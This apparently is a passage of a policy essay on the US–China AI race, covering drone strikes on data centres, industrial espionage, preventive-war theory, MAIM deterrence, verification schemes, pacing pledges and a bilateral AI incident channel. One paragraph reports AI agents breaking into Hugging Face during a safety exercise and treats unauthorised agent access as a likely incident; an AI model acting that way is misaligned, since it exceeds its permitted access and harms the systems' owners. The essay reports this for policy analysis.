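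The attacks show that drones can put expensive computing equipment out of action. Data centres are hard to hide, and Brookings notes that an attacker can disable a large cluster by damaging its cooling, transformers or generators. Underground construction and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by many cheap drones. American companies may build much larger AI centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia under agreements Trump announced in May 2025. These centres would be better targets for a government that wanted to slow an American AI project.

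### How to tell whether fear was the cause

Theft is good evidence of desperation only if desperate parties steal much more often than others. Suppose 60 per cent of companies that feared ruin stole secrets, and 40 per cent of other companies did. Someone who had put the chance that a company feared ruin at 50 per cent would raise it to only 60 per cent on learning that the company had stolen secrets.

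People steal secrets even in industries with no decisive prize, though nobody knows how often. In 2014 a California jury convicted a consultant of selling Chinese state-owned companies DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Prosecutors also charged one of those companies, the Pangang Group, but dropped the case mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. States that are ahead in technology also spy. Documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showed that the United States had broken into the network of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei when American technology was well ahead of China's.

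The most direct evidence would be a document written before the act, in which the people who ordered it gave the prospect of final defeat as their reason. Holtzendorff's memorandum is such a document for the German submarine campaign. Among technology companies, the messages and interviews in the Uber case come closest, but they concern the race in general and contain no order to steal files. Nothing comparable has emerged about distillation. Ding offered investors a business opportunity rather than a way to avoid defeat.

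If a company began stealing soon after a rival's breakthrough and stopped once it had caught up, fear would be a better explanation than habit. Researchers could also compare laboratories with similar opportunities to steal but different chances of winning, and check whether those further behind broke more rules. They would have to separate fear of a permanent defeat from the ordinary wish to save money, which laggards also have.

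The size of the risk a party takes is another clue to its motive. A company that distills a rival's model may lose some accounts, so almost any motive is enough to explain distillation. A government would need a much stronger motive to risk war by sabotaging a rival's training run.

Court records are unlikely to show whether a state has stolen a leading AI model because it feared losing the race. They mostly concern employees who left a trail on a company's computers, while intelligence services try to leave no trail and are rarely prosecuted. If such a theft has already happened, the public may not find out for years. The physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he had described the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet agents.

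## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

AI is too new for its history to settle this question, so analysts have asked how well the theory of preventive war applies to a race to AGI. Most doubt that the United States or China would start a war over the other's AI programme under present conditions. They disagree about what a government would do if it became convinced that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and about whether threatening sabotage in advance would make the race safer.

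### Preventing a monopoly and protecting one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether states might go to war to keep the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They assumed, rather than forecast, that rapid progress would continue. They then set out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and used three scenarios to consider how that pressure might lead to war. They found war unlikely, but thought a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

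Burdette and Demelash's framework builds on work by Fearon, Levy, Bas and Coe, and Debs and Monteiro, in which the risk of attack depends on the size and speed of the coming power shift, the odds of preventing it and the likely retaliation. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity only modestly over a decade. A power shift that small would hardly be worth a war, although Acemoglu based his estimate on the AI of the early 2020s, not on AGI.

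*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which appears to be a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusions but refers to preventive attacks and preventive military action instead of preventive war. An attack can fall far short of war, as Stuxnet did. Both versions conclude that war is unlikely, but that does not establish how likely sabotage is.

A state that has AGI might be more likely to attack a rival's programme than a state trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Before AGI exists, a government would have to risk war on a forecast that many of its own officials might not believe. A state that had built AGI would know from experience what it could do. It might also have better cyber weapons and defences than anyone else, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and reduce its own losses. Its target would be a programme that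 was still behind, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to stop the world's most advanced programme before it finishes.

A monopolist also has reasons not to attack. If a rival succeeded, the monopolist would lose its monopoly but would not be at the rival's mercy, so it has less to lose than a state facing someone else's monopoly. If its advantage is decisive, threats alone may stop the rival. The United States did not attack to protect its atomic monopoly.

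The finding matters to the losing party, which could become a target after it loses. A government that expects the winner to attack its laboratories later has less reason to accept defeat peacefully now. Bas and Coe found a similar effect in their model.

### The argument for MAIM

The best-known prediction of attacks on AI programmes comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that great powers would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would use force to prevent it. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They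 thought the leading AI powers were already in this situation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a worried state might escalate. It would begin by spying on its rival's project and might then secretly degrade the training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. They think states would probably not need to go as far as bombing.

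In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. He distinguishes a descriptive version of MAIM, which predicts that states will behave this way, from a normative version, which recommends it as a policy. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is wrong. If states are likely to sabotage one another and sabotage tends to escalate, governments have good reason to remove the motives for sabotage instead of relying on it.

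Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China. China can still hope to catch up with or overtake the United States. Russia has no comparable AI industry, and much of its standing depends on a nuclear arsenal that a sufficiently advanced AI might make obsolete. Most analyses of the race cover only the United States and China, and so leave out Russia, which has little chance of winning but could do great damage.

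A government can deter a rival with the threat of sabotage only if it can tell when the rival is making a bid for dominance and has a way of stopping the project that it would be willing to use. The rival must know about the threat and believe it. The rival must also believe that nobody will attack it if it holds back, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to slow down.

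MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in how much a country loses if it defies the threat. Suppose a government values a decisive advantage at 200 and would lose 10 if a rival wrecked its project. Racing is worthwhile if its chance of finishing is above about 5 per cent. If it would lose 1,000, as it might from nuclear retaliation, that chance would have to be above 83 per cent. The threat of sabotage alone is therefore a weak deterrent unless sabotage almost always works. Sabotage may still stop the project, but through repeated attacks rather than the mutual restraint of the Cold War.

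The timing is different too. A country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after it happens, if some of its weapons survive, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI programme before the rival finishes.

### Knowing when to act

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (April 2025) that the proposal needed changes before it could work as deterrence. He objected, among other things, that its red lines were unclear and that states could not see one another's progress clearly.

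Nuclear programmes give clearer signs of progress than AI programmes do. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and foreign instruments can detect a test explosion. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a customer-service assistant or a superintelligence. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a single observable event.

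Imperfect intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose 5 of every 100 large training projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies correctly identify 80 per cent of these but also raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the harmless projects. They would flag 4 real bids and 9 or 10 harmless projects, so only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be right. A government might accept that error rate for quietly slowing down a computer system, but it is unlikely to accept it for an air raid.

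Defenders of MAIM can answer that states do not need an exact measure of a rival's progress. A project large enough to matter employs many people and uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide completely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also name a danger sign, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research themselves and each generation speeds up work on the next. An unsure government could ask questions or spy before attacking. But AI already does part of this research, and its share can grow gradually, so two governments may disagree about whether either has reached that point.

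In September 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a government that rejects deterrence must still decide what to do when a rival approaches superintelligence, and that its other options are worse. This is a fair reply to critics who only point out flaws in MAIM, but the argument depends on how well the alternatives would work.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make misjudgement more likely (Kreps, Brundage et al., *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Kreps, who had earlier studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a quicker and more transparent race might be more stable. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers speed itself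 dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as on speed, because a fast but secret race would leave governments just as uncertain, with less time to discover that an alarm was false.

### How long sabotage would work

Peter Wildeford and Delaney object on different grounds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), doubting that a state could rely on sabotage to hold a rival back for long.

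Iran had to replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed, but an AI laboratory can keep copies of its models in several places and restart a damaged training run from a saved version. Its researchers would also still know what they had learned. Damage to chips or power supplies takes longer to repair, but a large country can move the work to other sites. The victim would also improve its security after each attack. Suppose a saboteur has to succeed three times to delay a project by a year, and its chance of success falls from 80 per cent to 60 and then to 40 as the defences improve. Its chance of succeeding all three times is about 19 per cent.

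A short delay may still be enough for a close follower, which only needs to reach superintelligence at about the same time as its rival. Estimates in 2026 put Chinese companies about six or seven months behind American ones. If sabotage halted American progress for seven months while Chinese laboratories continued at the same pace, the gap would close.

This plan has two problems. Chinese companies advance quickly partly because they follow American work, so halting American progress would probably slow them down as well. The United States could also sabotage Chinese laboratories in return. If each side delayed the other by seven months, the attacker would have gained no ground and made its rival more hostile.

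Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme could succeed at all. The nuclear cases suggest that sabotage can delay a programme by months or a couple of years, but the attackers were far ahead of their targets. A party losing an AI race would have to get past the defences of the country with the best AI, and those defences may include the best tools for finding intruders.

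### Escalation between nuclear powers

The United States and China could destroy each other's cities, a danger that did not exist when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) evaluates MAIM and raises escalation between nuclear powers as one of its main concerns. An attacker may intend only limited sabotage, but the victim could interpret code found in a data centre's power supply as preparation for a wider attack, especially during a crisis.

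Secrecy creates a further risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then think they had a good chance of winning a war, a misjudgement that Fearon identified as a cause of conflict.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the fear of escalation also restrains the victim. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and a nuclear power would have even stronger reasons to limit its response. A related idea in political science, the stability-instability paradox, holds that lesser attacks become safer when both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war. Nuclear weapons could therefore make covert sabotage more tempting, even though they make bombing a data centre extremely dangerous. But Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it, so its restraint may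 be a poor guide to what the United States or China would do.

Bombing would be a much bigger step. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside those countries' own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf, but Iran was already attacking American bases there, whereas a strike on Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. But the institute also expects much of the economy to come to depend on a few dozen very large sites, each a more valuable target than any data centre today.

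Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they cite the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if it could see the rival's leading AIs improving themselves very quickly. The Cuban comparison supports them only in part, because the missiles were weapons that American spy planes could photograph, and President Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike that some of his advisers wanted.

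War might also come indirectly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there would turn into war. A government could then damage its rival's AI programme during a conflict that began for other reasons, as happened in many of the attacks on nuclear facilities.

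Some critics want governments to avoid such threats altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning or slowing the race.

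### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike nor a perfect defence against the weapons that survived. Much of the fear behind these scenarios rests on the opposite view, that the winner could disarm or ignore other nuclear powers.

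A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even if the chance for each weapon were 99.9 per cent, at least one would survive nearly one time in five. These figures assume that each weapon's chance of survival doesn't depend on the others. A single flaw that disabled all of them at once would improve the attacker's odds.

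Fearon adds that the defender can respond by using decoys, moving weapons at random, disconnecting command systems from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would have to risk its cities on a plan it could never fully rehearse under real conditions. Fearon therefore concludes that even a country with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine whole societies.

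Rendall and colleagues do not think Fearon's argument settles the matter. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot currently conceive of, and they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a good reason not to treat Fearon's countermeasures as a guarantee, but it does not show how likely those countermeasures are to fail, and a government cannot plan an attack on the basis that anything might be possible.

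If Fearon is right, a losing party has less reason to attack. Its nuclear weapons would still protect it from invasion after its rival had won, and the rival's nuclear weapons would make attacking more dangerous. But his conclusion can prevent an attack only if the losing government believes it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect, regardless of what the technology can do.

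### The CNAS study and the Chinese reply

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, considers what the United States should do if China is about to win. It makes no judgement about when AGI will emerge. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and divides the competition into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one country is on the cusp of AGI
- one country has AGI and the other does not
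- both countries have AGI

An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase at the latest, and an attack to protect one would come in the third. CNAS notes that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody knows when AGI has arrived. A government could then think it was preventing a monopoly when one already existed.

CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse how they might halt a Chinese AGI programme, and at what point. It also advises them to be ready to steal the technology if China succeeds first, much as the Soviet Union stole American nuclear secrets in the 1940s. Theft might particularly suit the United States, because it has far more computing power than China and could run a stolen model on a larger scale. Its other recommendations include setting up diplomatic channels on AI with China and with allies.

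Press coverage focused on military options. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, discusses sabotaging the leading state's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His final option is "kinetic attacks" with missiles and bombs, which he describes as the most dangerous and most likely to escalate. TechRadar also says the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but the CNAS report assumes AGI only for the purpose of its analysis.

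Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, responded angrily, saying that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that CNAS has long advised the American government and that Stokes used to work at the White House, and warned that his ideas could enter official policy. It also said that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It noted that China and America both have nuclear weapons and said that the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centres "needs no elaboration".

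According to a video report on the Chinese portal Sina, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to begin assessing what intelligence such strikes would require. In the headline, an AI expert attributes the talk of attacks to American anxiety, which would make the talk itself an example of how a country behaves when it fears losing.

These are media commentaries, so they do not show how China's government would respond to an attack or even to an official threat. They do suggest a difficulty for MAIM, whose supporters want each side to understand that sabotage would follow only a bid for dominance. Global Times treated talk of strikes as an extreme form of a wider American effort to contain Chinese technology. A government that took the same view would not expect limits on its AI research to prevent an attack, and would have more reason to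 protect or hide its data centres.

### Belief, warning, sabotage and retaliation

Much of the disagreement comes down to four estimates. Let *b* be the chance that the rival's success would bring a decisive advantage, *t* the chance that an attack would come in time, *s* the chance that an attack in time would hold the rival back for long enough, and *r* the chance that it would lead to nuclear war. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and 200 in a nuclear war. The expected gain from attacking is then

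100 × *b* × *t* × *s* − 200 × *r*

In this invented example, covert sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of holding the rival back and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. The figures for bombing are 70 and 10 per cent. Each has a 50 per cent chance of coming in time.

| Belief in a decisive advantage | Gain from covert sabotage | Gain from bombing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | −18.25 |
| 20% | 2 | −13 |
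| 60% | 8 | 1 |
| 100% | 14 | 15 |

A government that doubts its rival would gain a decisive advantage does nothing, and a moderately worried one prefers sabotage. Bombing becomes the better choice only if the government is more than 95 per cent sure its rival would gain that advantage. Analysts who expect widespread sabotage and analysts who expect no war may therefore both be right.

China's beliefs therefore matter, and there is little sign that its leaders are close to that level of certainty. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as a still-developing mix of motives. AGI is rising on the government's list of priorities, but China's AI community does not organise around AGI as Silicon Valley does. That could change quickly if an American company demonstrated something dramatic.

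More warning could make an attack more or less likely. If the chance of acting in time rose from 50 to 90 per cent, bombing would become the better choice at a belief of about 53 per cent. If that chance fell to 10 per cent, bombing would never be worthwhile. A very fast breakthrough might pass without an attack because nobody had time to organise one. But governments can also use extra time to negotiate or check a doubtful report, which the formula leaves out.

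The value of *s* depends on what the attacker needs. A state that wants to stop its rival permanently will probably find sabotage disappointing, for the reasons Wildeford and Delaney give, but a close follower that needs a delay of only a few months might see the same sabotage as a success. Two governments can therefore agree on every technical fact and still estimate *s* differently.

In the example, the risk of nuclear war is the strongest reason not to bomb. If that risk were 20 per cent instead of 10, bombing would not be worthwhile even for a government certain of defeat. But the formula assumes that the losing side keeps its nuclear deterrent if it waits. A government that expects its rival's AI to neutralise that deterrent has more to lose by waiting, and Brundage warns that it might then feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

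## Measures that change the losing party's calculation

A losing party breaks the rules when it expects to gain more than it risks, and governments and companies can change each part of that calculation. In the earlier example, a party facing certain defeat would have 5 left after losing and 100 if it avoided defeat. An illegal act uses up 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of saving the party and a 50 per cent chance of being detected. The penalty for detection is whatever the party would have left after losing.

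| Change | Expected gain | Cost and expected penalty | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 4.5 | +5 |
| Defeat leaves it 10 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| The act has an 8 per cent chance of saving it | 7.6 | 4.5 | +3.1 |
| The chance of detection is 80 per cent | 9.5 | 6 | +3.5 |
| All three | 7.2 | 10 | −2.8 |

The three changes together deter the party, although no single one does. A measure that looks too weak on its own can therefore still be worth having.

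### Making defeat less costly

Promising the loser a share of the benefits is one way to leave it with more after a defeat. A company could adopt a windfall clause, which commits it in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits.

A court can enforce a windfall clause as long as the company is weaker than the state it operates in, but states have no comparable court to enforce their own commitments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a country will not or cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

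The loser's share is safest if the loser already holds it when the race ends, for instance as computing centres on its own territory or its own copies of advanced models. The winner would then have to take these assets by force, whereas it could simply withhold a share it had only promised. But the same assets would help the loser catch up, and a leader that fears this will refuse to hand them over. Medicines and other finished products would be easier to share, though they would do little to protect a government that fears for its independence.

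Security guarantees from the party that poses the threat have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. An outside guarantor would help only if it were still strong enough to oppose the winner.

The leader in a race can reassure a nuclear-armed rival by leaving it able to retaliate, because the rival's own arsenal doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did this by restricting American and Soviet missile defences, so that each country remained able to destroy the other. Both could check compliance using satellite photographs of sites such as radar stations. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States lawfully withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker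 than the Soviet Union had been. Similar limits on AI would be harder to check, because satellites can't show what software is doing.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others don't conclude it means to subjugate them. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Restraint is more convincing than a promise because the leading country gives something up, but it cannot prove how that country would behave once nobody could resist it.

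### Making the shift slower or smaller

In the bargaining example, the declining side attacked because its chance of winning a war would fall from 60 to 5 per cent in a single period. If the same fall took place in four equal steps, one per period, a deal would be possible. The rising side could give up the whole yield of 1 in each of four periods and still leave the declining side 2.4 at the end. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 × 2.4, or about 5.0, to the declining side, which is more than the 4.8 it could expect from attacking.

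If the declining side's position fell all at once after four quiet periods, that side would attack just before the fall. Pacing therefore helps if it spreads the shift out, but a pause followed by a sudden shift only postpones the danger. A cap on the computing power used to train each model could make successive models differ less. But developers would keep buying chips and improving their methods, and if the cap suddenly ended, they could use all the chips and methods they had accumulated.

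In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, and the news agency ANI reported that he promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

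These calls have so far produced more disclosure than slowing. On 5 November METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and the newsletter thezvi reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Amodei published his essay while METR was still working on the study, so the study provides little evidence about whether Anthropic has slowed since.

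OpenAI has proposed a possible yardstick for pacing by publishing figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A speed limit needs some such measure, but a rival government has no reason to trust a number a company calculates for itself. By early December Amodei had written a second essay, which sets out five elements as a minimum for AI legislation (thezvi discusses it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

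The American government has focused on how companies supervise their models. On 3 December the White House met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set deadlines for a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the deadlines concerns the speed of development, and the accord doesn't bind any Chinese company. President Trump has said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

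Agreed limits can backfire by making a temporary ranking look permanent, which is one reason Japanese officers resented the naval treaties. A cap on AI training that left American companies six months ahead could cause the same resentment in China, while one that let Chinese companies catch up would worry American officials. An agreement might have to let the trailing side grow somewhat, which the leader would accept only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it valued its lead.

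### Making theft and attack less likely to succeed

A developer can make its model weights harder to steal by limiting who has access to them, requiring several people to approve any copy and restricting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. This reduces the chance that a losing party can save itself by stealing them. But a rival that can't steal the weights may see force as its only way to catch up, so a project with better security also needs to be able to survive an attack.

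Dispersal is one way to provide that protection. If a raid has a 70 per cent chance of disabling any one site, an attacker who raids four sites has only a 24 per cent chance of stopping a project that can continue from any one of them. This assumes that the sites don't share a power supply or a software flaw that would disable them together. But dispersal makes theft easier, since there are more buildings to guard and more people with access, and it can slow training because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances.

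Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Submarine-based missiles, for instance, gave each superpower weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so neither had to strike first for fear of losing its arsenal.

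The two parts of Rideout change the losing party's calculation in different ways. Resilient laboratories make sabotage less likely to work. Defences against a rival's new weapons make second place less dangerous, because a country that can still protect itself hasn't suffered a decisive defeat. The strategy could therefore calm a losing party as well as protect a leader. For it to calm whichever country is behind, China would need comparable defences, which American officials may not welcome. The case for Rideout also rests on an analogy with nuclear weapons, and it fails if superintelligence can overcome any defence a weaker country prepares.

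Mazarr compares resilience with the ability to retaliate. He argues that MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage, reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides must keep one ready. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence quickly could even use it to block the other's attack.

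Resilience can still look threatening to a rival, who may see new bunkers and air defences as preparation for a final sprint. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive edge.

Secrecy makes this worse. Mazarr recommends hiding parts of the American AI system, but he also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's. If both governments followed this advice, each would try to learn what the other was trying to hide. Hardened buildings in known places would cause less suspicion than secret ones. Governments could keep model weights and training methods secret without hiding the number and location of large data centres, though known locations also help an attacker find targets.

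### Making breaches visible and false alarms rarer

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

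Daley applies the lesson to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing on specified chips, and undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the figures didn't match. Some chips could use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing the training method. The parties would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

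This would limit surprise rather than capability, which makes it easier to accept than a cap. But the access that inspectors need to confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, a finding Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. If the parties restrict access to protect their secrets, opponents at home can use the remaining doubts to demand more inspections. AI tools for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also extract more secrets.

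Daley thinks such a scheme is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large lead would bring a decisive advantage, the party behind would want warning and the leader would have little reason to give it. The scheme is therefore hardest to negotiate in the kind of race that makes a losing party desperate. It would also need the cooperation of other countries that host many chips.

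Monitoring could greatly reduce false alarms where both sides accept it. In the earlier example, intelligence agencies wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless projects, and only about 30 per cent of their alarms were right. If records and visits cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 80 per cent of the alarms would be right. One alarm in five would still be false, so it makes sense to ask questions before taking any action that can't be undone.

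METR's study at Anthropic suggests what evaluators with good access can learn. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study was separate from the planned system of embedded evaluators but illustrated that system's value. Anthropic removed much of the report before publication. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder for others to check, but argued that explaining what drove the acceleration could help competitors speed up too.

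A foreign government would probably want to choose its own evaluators, and accurate information won't always calm it. A rival that learns the leader's research has doubled in speed may conclude it has less time than it thought. Tan recommends combining checks with prize-sharing, so that news of a rival's lead is less likely to provoke a rushed deployment near the end of the race.

### The US-China channel

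After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the talks had begun and the channel was still being set up. He also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

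The planned US-China AI incident channel would be useful if an AI system caused damage that looked like a deliberate attack. In July hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If similar agents entered a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might assume that Washington had sent them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that unauthorised access by an AI agent was a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

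A warning helps only if the other side believes it. A state that had sabotaged a laboratory could use the same channel to call the damage an accident, so messages would need supporting evidence, such as computer logs. The governments would then face Daley's problem of revealing secrets along with the proof. Even so, a channel requires far less of them than inspections do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, when they could not agree on inspections.

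After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding might prevent an automated escalation, but it does not address a deliberate decision to attack.

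Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their armed forces have a separate channel, and their officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

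### Making penalties bite before the race is decided

Penalties need to come quickly, because a party that has already suffered a decisive defeat has little left to lose. Criminal trials are slow, and Linwei Ding was sentenced more than four years after he began copying Google's files. A court order can come much sooner. Within three months of Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, the judge had barred Anthony Levandowski from working on Uber's lidar. Companies could shorten the delay further by depositing money with a neutral third party in advance and forfeiting it if they break an agreement.

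States can impose export controls and sanctions on each other faster than any court can act. On 16 November the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

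These controls differ from a penalty because they apply whether or not China breaks a rule. In the opening example, suppose the controls cut what the party would have left after defeat from 5 to 2. The balance in favour of cheating would rise from 5 to 6.8, because the party would have more reason to avoid defeat and less to lose from a penalty. But controls can also make cheating less attractive, since a stolen model is less useful to a country without enough chips to run it. If the shortage also cut the chance that theft would save the party from 10 to 8 per cent, the balance would be about 4.8, close to the original 5.

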